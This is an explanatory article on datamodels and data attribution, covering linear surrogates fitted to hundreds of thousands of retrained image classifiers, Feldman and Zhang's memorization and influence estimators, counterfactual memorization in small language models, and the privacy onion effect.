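# Datamodels: predicting a model's outputs from which training examples it saw

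## What a datamodel is

A datamodel is a function that predicts a machine-learning model's output on one fixed input, using only a list of the examples the model was trained on. Ilyas, Park and colleagues named the idea in *Datamodels* (2022) and tested it on image classifiers. Datamodels are part of the study of data attribution, which traces the behaviour of trained models back to their training data.

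A datamodel is a formula that predicts, without retraining, what a model's output on a particular input would have been if the model had been trained on a different subset of its training data. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat, and we want to know whether it would still do so without a certain hundred of its training photographs. We could delete the hundred, train again from scratch and check. But that takes a whole training run, or several because training involves chance, and it tests only one subset. A training set of 50,000 examples has 2^50,000 subsets.

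### The definition

The training set is the full pool of examples, each an input paired with its correct label. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns a training set into a trained model, including the network's architecture, the optimiser's settings and any random choices. The target example is the input for which the datamodel predicts the trained model's output. It can come from a test set or from the training set. If it comes from the training set, the datamodel is fitted only on subsets that don't contain it.

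The output has to be a single number, and for classifiers Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for every class and picks the class with the highest one. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives a cat photograph a score of 4 for "cat" and 3 for the runner-up, "dog", the margin is 1. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −1. A negative margin means that the network has misclassified the image. A record of only right or wrong would work less well because it discards the model's confidence. It is also often the same for every model, and a regression can't learn anything from an output that never changes. Ilyas and colleagues found that over 30% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, were either classified correctly by every model they trained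 or misclassified by every one.

The input to a datamodel is the inclusion vector, also called the "characteristic vector" or "indicator vector", which has one entry per training example. An entry is 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The vector contains no pixels or labels. A datamodel therefore cannot predict the effect of adding an example from outside the original pool or correcting a wrong label, because no entry represents either change.

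A datamodel is a surrogate model, meaning a simple function fitted to imitate one that is complicated or takes a lot of computation. The technique goes back at least to statistical work on computer experiments in the 1980s. Interpretability researchers often fit surrogates by holding a trained model fixed and varying the pixels of its input. To fit a datamodel, they instead hold the input fixed and vary the training set. One advantage is that deleting a training example is well defined, whereas it is hard to say what deleting a pixel would mean, since turning it black only changes its value.

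Ilyas and colleagues define the datamodel by treating the search for a surrogate as supervised learning, the ordinary task of fitting a function to inputs that come with correct answers. Here each "example" is a whole training subset, written as its inclusion vector, and its "label" is the output of a model retrained on that subset. The procedure runs as follows. Draw a random subset of the training set, train a model on it from scratch, evaluate the model on the target example, and write down the margin beside the inclusion vector. Repeat this many times. Then choose the parameters θ that bring the function's predictions closest to the recorded margins, usually in squared error:

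θ = the value of w that minimises (1/m) · Σᵢ [ g(zᵢ; w) − f(x; Sᵢ) ]²

In this formula, m is the number of subsets, zᵢ is the inclusion vector of subset Sᵢ, f(x; Sᵢ) is the model's output on target x after training on Sᵢ, and g is the datamodel. Some of the pairs are held out of the fit, and the error on them measures how well g predicts outputs for subsets it was not fitted to.

Nothing in the definition settles the form of g, which could itself be a neural network. Ilyas and colleagues took a linear function, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) still describes datamodels in the same way:

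g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_d z_d

A linear datamodel has one weight for each of the d training examples and an intercept, θ₀. It predicts the output for a new subset by adding the weights of the examples in that subset to the intercept. Linear datamodels closely predicted deep networks' average margins on random subsets, though there is no obvious reason this would work, since training takes hundreds of steps through a complicated loss landscape.

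The definition also includes a rule for drawing the subsets. Ilyas and colleagues draw at random from all subsets containing a fixed fraction α of the training set, called the subsampling fraction. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, instead include each example independently with probability p. This makes the mathematics easier and differs little from the first rule when the training set is large. Under either rule, the fit is good on average over subsets drawn by that rule, and its accuracy on other subsets has to be checked by experiment.

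### Two near-duplicate photographs

A toy example shows what the weights mean. Photographs A and B are near-duplicates, such as two shots of the same frog taken a second apart, and the target example is a third picture of that frog. The output is 1 if at least one of A and B is in the training set and 0 otherwise. A and B are each included independently with probability one half, so the four possible subsets are equally likely.

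| Photographs in the training set | True output | Prediction | True output minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Because the design is balanced, least squares gives A a weight equal to the average output with A minus the average output without it. The output is always 1 when A is present and averages 0.5 when A is absent, because it then depends on B. A's weight is therefore 0.5, and by symmetry so is B's. The average output over the four subsets is 0.75. Each photograph is present half the time, so it contributes 0.25 to that average, which leaves an intercept of 0.25. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. The output's variance is 0.1875, so the linear fit accounts for two thirds of the variation.

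The weights capture that both photographs help equally. They also correctly predict the loss from deleting both, which is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. But they miss the redundancy. If both photographs are present and someone deletes only A, the output stays at 1, while the datamodel predicts a drop of 0.5. Its prediction of 1.25 when both are present is not a possible output. The exact formula is A + B − A×B, where A and B stand for the photographs' entries in the inclusion vector. The product term is an interaction, the part of a group's effect that is not the sum of its members' separate effects, and a linear function has no product terms. More retraining would not shrink these errors, since they come from the form of the function. The weights also depend on the fifty-fifty sampling and change when the photographs are included more or less often.

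Real retraining experiments can reproduce this situation. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) sets up a task with eight groups of training facts, two of which carry the same relation. One of the outputs each surrogate must predict concerns that redundant pair. Eight groups have only 256 subsets, few enough to train a model on each one and compare every surrogate's predictions with the actual outputs.

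The toy case also shows how a datamodel weight differs from an older quantity, the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a model's output when one removes a single training example and retrains. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it as the probability that a model trained on the full set classifies an input correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without the example does. With both frog photographs in the full set, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though deleting both destroys the prediction. The datamodel weight of A is 0.5, the average of its effect when B is present (zero) and when B is absent (1). Saunshi and colleagues prove that whenever examples enter the training subset independently, an example's least-squares weight, fitted without a penalty, equals its average effect over random subsets. The leave-one-out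 effect is therefore the right number for predicting what happens when A alone is deleted from a finished dataset, while the datamodel weight is more informative about which data a prediction rests on.

### An algorithm's average behaviour

Neural networks start from random weights and usually see their training examples in random order, so two runs on identical data yield different networks. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, disagreed substantially in their predictions between runs on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. The disagreement was greater on misclassified images but also occurred on correctly classified ones.

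Overall quality varies much less between training runs than individual predictions do. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves of 5,000 and tested whether a random seed that did well on one half also did better than average on the other. It concluded that the variation in accuracy between runs is largely noise from a finite test set, and that the networks barely differ in real quality. Two equally good networks can still differ on a particular image, which matters for datamodels because each one predicts the output for a single image.

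For this reason a datamodel describes a learning algorithm and not any single trained network. The output for a given subset is a random quantity, and a fit by squared error aims at its mean. The prediction is thus an answer to "what output would we get, on average over random seeds, if we trained afresh on this subset?" Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the point with a decomposition that holds for any predictor of this sort:

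expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across runs

A better datamodel reduces the first term. No function of the training data can reduce the second, because the data are the same in all of those runs. The second term disappears only if one fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that each subset leads to exactly one output. Ilyas and Engstrom call this the single-model setting. It is the right setting for finding out how a training example affected the particular network in use, which an ordinary datamodel cannot show.

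Averaging has its own drawback, because it hides how a training example affects the spread of outputs across training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the whole distribution of outputs is what matters. In a small regression problem with one input variable, they found a training example whose removal shifted the average output only modestly but made the outputs of retrained models vary far more. A different example had the largest effect on the average. A datamodel fitted to averages would rank that example above the first and miss the first example's effect on the spread.

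### One datamodel per target, and mostly zero weights

Every target example has its own datamodel, since the training images that matter for a picture of a ship are unlikely to matter for a picture of a deer. Once a network has been retrained, evaluating it on another image takes very little compute, so one pool of networks supplies the labels for all the datamodels. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues fitted a datamodel to each of the 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each datamodel has 50,000 weights, for a total of three billion.

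Most of the weights ought to be zero, or near it, because any one prediction probably depends on a small part of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues therefore fit the weights with the lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty to the squared error. The penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pulls all weights toward zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. Statisticians call a regression with many zero weights sparse. By the formula that Saunshi and colleagues derive, a penalty of λ = 0.1 would lower the two frog weights from 0.5 to 0.3, and from λ = 0.25 upward both would be zero. The penalty only makes the fit worse in a problem that small, but it helps when there are tens of thousands of weights to estimate from noisy outputs, because an unpenalised fit picks up accidents of the sampled subsets and then predicts outputs for new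 subsets poorly.

### The two image datasets

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each is a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph from one of ten classes, which include airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Networks train quickly on such small images, which is important because datamodels require training a new network on each training subset.

The other dataset in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments is FMoW (Functional Map of the World), which contains satellite images labeled by land use, such as "port" or "arena". They kept only images from 2012, which left 21,404 for training and 3,138 for testing, in 62 classes and at a size of 224 by 224 pixels. Networks trained on all the data classified 93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only about 34% of those in FMoW, partly because the researchers trained from scratch instead of starting from a network pretrained on other images.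 This lowered accuracy but kept outside data from affecting the results. A typical margin is therefore positive on CIFAR-10 and negative on FMoW.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested datamodels and related methods in several ways, and success on one test does not guarantee success on the others. Retraining on new random subsets directly measures a datamodel's accuracy, but only for subsets like those used to fit it. Deleting examples with large weights is a harder test because the remaining training set no longer resembles a random subset. If the prediction flips, the deleted examples mattered, though deleting a smaller set might also have flipped it. Mathematical analysis can explain why a linear fit succeeds or fails, given assumptions about how the subsets are chosen and how the output depends on them.

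Statisticians have tested the fragility of published results in a similar way, by dropping a few observations and checking whether the conclusion still holds. This work is relevant to datamodels by analogy. People can also confirm that the training images with the largest weights show the same scene as the target image, which can't be determined from a margin. But resemblance alone doesn't prove that those images influenced the model's output.

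Other studies compare surrogates on shared retraining data. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) retrained a model after removing each of 455 training points, and separately fitted a linear surrogate to 1,000 models trained on subsets of 430 points. It compared both sets of scores with influence functions, which approximate the leave-one-out effect using derivatives instead of retraining. This kind of comparison ranks methods on one task but doesn't show how they would perform on a larger one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* examines whether training data affect small and large models in the same way. If they do, retraining small models can replace experiments that would take too much compute to run on large ones.

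## Comparing models trained with and without an example

The simplest use of many retrained networks is to compare averages. Take a training example and a target, and sort the networks by whether their training subset contained the example. Then subtract one group's accuracy on the target from the other's:

influence of example i on a target = (share of models trained with i that classify the target correctly) − (share of models trained without i that do)

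Feldman and Zhang introduced this estimator two years before the datamodels paper. When the target is example i itself, they call the result the example's memorization score. A score near 1 means networks label the image correctly only if it was in their training set. A score near 0 means training on the image makes no difference, usually because the other images are enough to predict its label.

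### One pool of models for every example

Measuring leave-one-out effects directly takes about 1/σ² training runs per example to get an estimate with standard deviation σ. For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is five million runs.

Feldman and Zhang train one pool of networks on random subsets and use it for every example. With 4,000 networks that each see 70% of the data, any given image is in the training subset of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200. A different image divides the same 4,000 networks in a different way. Because the subsets are random, the two groups differ in their other training images only by chance, as the two arms of a clinical trial do, so the difference in accuracy estimates a causal effect. Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the expected squared error for t models:

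expected squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

Here p is the smaller of the share of the data in each subset and the share left out. For 4,000 models and 70% subsets, the typical error is at most about 0.035. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so the method stays practical because larger training sets don't require more models for the same error bound. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which estimates a related measure of each example's value, calls the same technique "maximum sample reuse" and says it reduces computation by a factor of n, the number of examples. According to *TRAP* (2026), even two models give an unbiased estimate when each example has a one-half chance of inclusion, but the estimate from a single pair is very noisy.

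Like a datamodel weight, the estimate is an average over random subsets and can differ from the leave-one-out effect. For the two frog photographs in the previous section, A's estimated influence equals the share of subsets that lack B, which is 0.3 with 70% subsets, 0.1 with 90% subsets and zero on the full dataset. Estimates from larger subsets are therefore closer to the leave-one-out effect, but fewer models are trained without the example. At 99%, only about 40 of 4,000 networks would lack a given image. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise.

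The estimate is also a regression weight, up to rescaling, as the next section explains. But an average effect alone does not predict the output of a model trained on a particular subset.

### The long-tail hypothesis

Feldman and Zhang wanted to test an explanation of why networks fit labels that look useless. Deep networks typically classify 95–100% of their training examples correctly, including mislabeled ones, even when they do much worse on new data. Under the standard theory of overfitting, a simpler model that doesn't fit the oddest examples is preferable. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that for many natural datasets, leaving those examples unfitted would reduce accuracy.

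His argument treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset of n examples will contain some of them exactly once. Suppose the algorithm cannot infer the label of such a singleton from the rest of the data. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all images, memorizing the singleton's label should reduce the error on future images by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, memorizing the label barely reduces the error. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart, so an algorithm has to memorize the useless singletons to get the benefit of the useful ones. It also has to memorize mislabeled singletons, as long as each label was more likely than not to be right. In a common subpopulation, the algorithm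 can use the other examples to detect a wrong label.

Feldman turns this into an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The factor τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the dataset. It depends only on n and the distribution of frequencies. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. An algorithm that doesn't fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm, whose error rate is about 15% with ten balanced classes.

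The result assumes that rare labels can't be predicted from the other data, and that learning one member of a subpopulation helps with the rest. Nobody can observe the true subpopulation frequencies of a photo collection, so Feldman and Zhang tested consequences of the theory instead. If the theory is right, many memorized training images should each improve accuracy on a few similar test images, and most of those test images should depend on just one training image.

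### Memorized images and the test images that need them

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes; and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorization scores above 0.25. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled.

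Deleting that 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen images. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is modest. The randomly chosen images included about a third of the memorized ones, so the experiment does not compare memorized images with unmemorized ones.

The evidence from individual pairs of training and test images is stronger. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

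| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images involved | Share of test set | Test images that depend on one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So these training images helped almost exclusively with the test images the estimator had matched them to. Influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in one session, an artefact of data collection. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were unrelated photographs of similar-looking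 objects.

These results show that memorizing rare images helps a model. The claim that it must also memorize useless ones to get this benefit is still theoretical, because the experiment did not test whether some algorithm could distinguish useful rare images from useless ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorization also helps a model combine rare features.

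Researchers also disagree about what the score measures. Large networks fit nearly every training image, so the first term in the estimator is usually close to 1 and, as Feldman and Zhang had pointed out, the score is roughly one minus the accuracy on that image of models that never saw it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the score measures generalization, meaning how well the other data predict the image's label, rather than memorization. It found no correlation between recomputed CIFAR-100 scores and how accurately a network can predict random labels attached to its training images. A high score identifies a label that the network could not have inferred from the other data, but it doesn't show how much detail about the image the network has stored.

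### The same comparison on text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the design to documents. They replaced classification accuracy with the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. They used three collections of documents, RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the first 2.1 million or so documents, so any document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

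The highest-scoring texts were unconventional, such as tables, passages in capitals and pages that mix languages. A soup recipe from RealNews scored 0.58. Reports of specific events tended to have intermediate scores, while articles generated from a template scored close to zero, including two near-identical notices about stock options that both scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even models trained on them could not learn to predict them. On RealNews, 85% of documents never rose above 0.2 during training.

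Zhang and colleagues designed the measure to ignore common text. If a passage has many copies, models that miss one copy will usually see another, so removing one copy changes little. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). Measures based on what a model reproduces when it generates text rise with the number of copies, since models repeat frequent passages most. A low score is therefore poor evidence of privacy. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that records with near-duplicates were considerably easier to extract from a model than their low scores suggested. Comparing the largest influence on a record with the second largest was a better way to detect such records, since a near-duplicate's influence on a record can be nearly as strong as the record's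 influence on itself.

Comparing the same models also shows which training documents affect predictions on validation documents. Most validation documents were barely influenced by any single training document. The pairs with the strongest influence had nearly identical text, and those with intermediate influence were often two reports of the same event. Influence was weaker again for training documents with memorization scores above 0.4, possibly because many of them were low-quality text with nothing useful for predicting other documents.

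It is uncertain how far these results carry over to current language models. The models tested were tiny by today's standards, and each went through its data 60 times, although overfitting began at around the fifth pass. More passes produced more memorization, so the amount measured depends on this training schedule. Repeating the experiment with much larger models would take far more computation, because hundreds of them would have to be trained.

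### Stability across seeds, architectures and sizes

With enough models, chance has little effect on the scores. Feldman and Zhang got very similar memorization scores on CIFAR-100 from two independent pools of 2,000 ResNet50 networks. Their lists of influential pairs were less stable because many influences lie near the cutoff. The two pools produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list appeared in the other. On text, 96 models per pool were enough for separate pools to rank documents very similarly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP (2022)*, which estimated scores with influence functions instead of retraining, found rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between three seeds on one sentiment dataset.

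Feldman and Zhang also repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with three other architectures. The memorized images and influential pairs largely matched those from ResNet50, and the differences were larger where the architectures differed more in accuracy. They also tried a shortcut in which they trained one network on all the data, kept its internal representation of each image and retrained only the final layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full retraining. The representation had already been trained on the images that the subsets left out.

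Model size matters more. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) trained 400 networks of each of several sizes on 70% subsets of the training data. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to 20 layers, then declined slightly. By that depth the networks fitted almost every training image, so any further improvement on unseen images could only lower the score. On ImageNet, where even the largest networks did not fit every training image, the average kept rising with size.

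Trends vary between individual images, which the averages do not show. Counting only changes of at least 0.1, Lukasik and colleagues found that scores on CIFAR-100 stayed constant for 39.5% of images, rose with size for 29.8%, rose and then fell for 18.7%, and fell for 10.5%. These counts do not support the paper's abstract, which describes falling scores as the usual pattern. Many images with rising scores were ambiguous or mislabeled. An image in the "long tail" for one network may therefore be easy for another. Proxies that take less compute, such as the average confidence in the correct label during training, correlate with the scores but do not capture these trends.

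Lukasik and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one's outputs, reduced memorization and improved test accuracy. This seems to contradict the long-tail hypothesis. But 97% of the images whose memorization scores fell were ones that larger networks memorize more, a group with many ambiguous or wrong labels. They explain the improvement by saying that the small network does better on easier images when it doesn't have to fit these. Memorizing rare, correctly labeled images could still help, though the result suggests that a training method can avoid some of the useless memorization.

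*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimated memorization in language models without retraining them. It used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares changes in a treated group with changes in an untreated one. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The pattern of memorization in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model fairly well, but the models with 70 and 160 million parameters were less reliable predictors.

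### From single examples to groups

The effect of removing a group of examples does not always equal the sum of their individual estimated influences. When models are trained on 70% subsets of the data, each of the two frog photographs has an estimated influence of 0.3. These add up to 0.6, but deleting both photographs lowers the output by 1.

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini et al., 2022) found a related problem in real networks. It studied membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from a model's output whether an image was in its training set. The attack compares that output with the outputs of other models trained with and without the image. The paper scored each CIFAR-10 image by how often the attack succeeded, and scores from two sets of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998. It then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and retrained. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%,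 the attack had originally detected 1.5% of the training images. The original scores implied that it would detect 0.1% of the remaining 45,000, but it detected 0.6%. Images that had been safe became exposed once the more extreme outliers were gone, whereas removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect. An image's score can therefore change when the rest of the dataset changes, even if the score was measured precisely.

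A datamodel predicts the output of a model trained on a chosen subset of the training examples. Zhang and colleagues judged fitting one infeasible for their language models, because Ilyas and colleagues had trained 300,000 networks to do so for CIFAR-10.

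## Fitting linear datamodels from hundreds of thousands of retrained models

To predict a model's output from the subset of CIFAR-10 it was trained on, Ilyas and colleagues had to estimate the effects of all 50,000 training images together, using outputs that vary with the random seed. They trained a very large number of small networks and fit a lasso regression for each target.

### Building one pool of networks

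The researchers trained a 9-layer ResNet on each random subset of CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer ResNet on each random subset of FMoW. A CIFAR-10 subset has 25,000 images when the subsampling fraction α is 50%. The researchers could discard a network once they had recorded its margins on every training and test image.

The records form two tables with one row per network. The inclusion table has a column for each training image and shows whether the image was in the network's subset. The margin table has a column for each target. Fitting a datamodel means regressing one column of margins on the whole inclusion table. Because the inclusion table is the same for every target, the same networks can be used to fit datamodels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two tables that Ilyas and colleagues released for CIFAR-10 at α = 50% take up 49 gigabytes.

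Datamodels for similar images have correlated errors because they are fitted to the same pool of networks. A network that does unusually well on one photograph of a dog is likely to do unusually well on other dogs too. Good results on 10,000 test images are therefore weaker evidence than 10,000 independent checks would be.

The researchers built a separate pool for each of several values of α. Each accuracy below is for networks trained on subsets of the size set by the corresponding α.

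| α | CIFAR-10 networks | Their test accuracy | FMoW networks | Their test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | – |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

These add up to just under four million networks, not counting another 10,000 per pool for evaluation. The pools differ in size because fitting the regression requires many subsets with each image and many without it, and at α = 10%, any one image is in only a tenth of the subsets. In every CIFAR-10 pool, each image is present in about 150,000 or more subsets and absent from about 150,000 or more. For FMoW, the figure is 75,000.

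A CIFAR-10 network at α = 50% took 17 seconds to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The 300,000 networks therefore took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or a little over a week on a machine with eight A100s. Much of this speed came from FFCV, a library that loads images fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Training this many models is feasible only when each run is this short, which rules it out for pretraining large language models.

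### Why the regression predicts margins

Besides correctness and margins, the researchers considered the probability the network assigns to the correct class and the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

The researchers chose between the candidates with a check based on the standard linear regression model, which assumes that the outputs for a fixed set of inputs are normally distributed around their mean. To test this directly for neural networks, they trained 200 networks on the same random subset of CIFAR-10 and checked, for each test image, whether the 200 outputs looked normally distributed.

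Each test produces a p-value, and if the outputs are normal, the p-values for different images should spread evenly between 0 and 1. This was true for margins, but for correctness, probability and loss, the test rejected normality for almost every image, probably because these outputs have a limit that many networks come close to. For example, a probability can't exceed 1, so the probabilities for an easy image bunch up just below it, while a margin can keep growing.

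Ilyas and colleagues call this test a heuristic, because normally distributed scatter is neither necessary nor sufficient for least squares to predict well. The comparison described below, in which they changed only the output being predicted, is better evidence for using margins.

### Fitting the weights and choosing the penalty

For each target x, the lasso finds the intercept θ₀ and the weights w that minimise

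(1/m) · Σᵢ 1[x ∉ Sᵢ] · ( θ₀ + w·zᵢ − f(x; Sᵢ) )² + λ · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here w·zᵢ is the sum of the weights of the images in subset Sᵢ. The factor 1[x ∉ Sᵢ] equals 1 if the subset lacks the target x and 0 otherwise. It is always 1 for a test image, but for a training image it removes every network that trained on the target. Such a network usually gets the target right whatever else it has seen, so its margin carries little information about the influence of the other images. This leaves about 150,000 CIFAR-10 networks for each training image at both α = 50% (half of 300,000) and α = 75% (a quarter of 600,000).

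The researchers chose the penalty λ separately for each target. They set aside 50,000 networks, fitted the regression on the rest with 100 different penalties, and kept the penalty whose fit best predicted the margins of the networks set aside. The penalties were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with the largest 100 times the smallest. They then refitted the datamodel on the whole pool with the chosen penalty.

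Fitting the regressions also required a lot of computation. The inclusion table for α = 50% is about 60 gigabytes, and standard lasso programs either ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time. An existing GPU program took several GPU-hours per datamodel. At that rate, fitting 60,000 datamodels would have taken far more computation than training the networks. The researchers adapted the program to fit the datamodels for a whole test set in one pass over the inclusion table, which cut the time by a factor of roughly 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

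### Accuracy on new random subsets

To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new subsets of the same size and compared the predicted margins with those of networks trained on them. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks on each new subset and averaged their margins on the target. The correlation between the predictions and these averages was above 0.99.

Datamodels predict the output of a single training run much less accurately. In a separate comparison, the predictions of datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the outputs of individual networks, averaged over the CIFAR-10 test images. Rank correlation measures how well two lists agree in their ordering, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

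The two figures are compatible, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that, for one image, changing the random seed causes nine times as much variance in the margin as changing the subset. A datamodel that perfectly predicted each subset's average margin would have a correlation of √(1/10), or about 0.32, with the margins of single runs. Averaging 100 runs per subset divides the variance from the seeds by 100, which raises the correlation to √(1/1.09), or about 0.96.

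The researchers pooled all the test images, which also raises the correlation, because some images are easy for models trained on almost any subset and others are hard. A datamodel with only an intercept would capture that difference. The relationship does hold within single images, which the researchers illustrate with three chosen at random, but 0.99 does not measure how closely a typical datamodel follows one image from subset to subset. The results for FMoW were similar, although the networks trained on it misclassify most images.

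They also compared the datamodels' squared error with a noise floor, which they estimated from the spread of margins among networks trained on the same data. A datamodel's error may exceed this floor because the pool of networks is too small to find the best weights, or because the true relationship isn't linear. Adding networks reduces only the first source of error. The error levelled off only with far more networks than studies of influence usually train.

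The penalty mattered more than the size of the pool. Without one, datamodels fitted on 300,000 networks had a larger error on new subsets than datamodels fitted on 10,000 networks with the best penalty. A standard approximation for least squares helps explain this. Estimating d weights from m noisy outputs adds about d/(m − d) times the noise variance to the error on new data. With 50,000 weights and 300,000 networks, that is a fifth of the noise variance. If the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, as in the made-up case, the added error is 1.8 times the signal variance, and the fit would predict worse than the intercept alone. The lasso avoids most of this error by keeping only the weights that the data support strongly.

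Accuracy on random subsets leaves several things untested, including accuracy on subsets of other sizes. Every CIFAR-10 subset at α = 50% has exactly 25,000 images, so adding 0.0001 to all 50,000 weights and subtracting 2.5 from the intercept would leave every prediction for these subsets unchanged. The prediction for the full training set, however, would rise by 2.5. No test on random halves can distinguish the two datamodels. The lasso selects between them by penalizing large weights, which assumes that smaller weights are more accurate. That assumption is reasonable, but the data from the retrained networks don't test it.

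Random subsets also don't show what happens when a whole group of related images is missing. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 100 of the 200 training images most similar to a target, and among 300,000 random halves, probably none would contain fewer than 65. Predicting the margin with all 200 gone is therefore an extrapolation, and testing it requires retraining without those images.

A datamodel can predict margins well and still have the wrong weight for a particular training image, because small errors in many weights partly cancel when the weights are added up. The researchers didn't compute confidence intervals for the weights and left that for future work. They also had little explanation for why a linear function can predict the outputs of deep networks at all, a question that later mathematical work examined.

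### How the subset size changes the weights

Each datamodel is fitted at one subset fraction α, which affects which training images receive large weights. Suppose that networks classify a target correctly exactly when their training subset contains at least one of ten near-identical photographs. Adding one of the ten then helps only if the other nine are missing. If each photograph enters the subset independently with probability α, the other nine are missing with probability (1 − α)⁹, which is about 0.39 at α = 10% and 0.002 at α = 50%. Each photograph's weight is substantial at α = 10% and close to zero at α = 50%, although at either fraction the networks would misclassify the target if all ten were deleted.

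Ilyas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always contain enough similar planes, so the margin hardly varies and no single image gets much weight. Small subsets sometimes lack most of the similar planes, so the regression can divide the joint effect of these planes among them.

They expect large subsets to work better for an unusual target that depends on only a few training images. Networks trained on most of the data get the target right unless one of those images is missing, so the regression can identify them. In small subsets, so much else is missing that the margin varies for many reasons, and the regression spreads the weight over a large group of images.

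The CIFAR-10 photographs give some support to this account. For one target, the largest weights in the datamodel at α = 10% were on near-duplicates that did not stand out in the datamodel at α = 50%. For other targets, the larger subsets did better. These are selected examples, and the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis.

They tested the effect of α more systematically in a simulation where they could calculate the true effects of removing data. The training set had 125 data points, each described by 150 yes-or-no features, and the model was an ordinary linear regression. Some features were present in a tenth of the points and others in up to half. For various values of α, they fitted datamodels to a million subsets, then used each set of datamodels to predict the effect of removing every point with a given feature. The predictions agreed best with the true effects when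 α was high for rare features and when it was low for common ones. The simulation confirms the direction of the effect in a simple model, but it doesn't identify the best α for a deep network.

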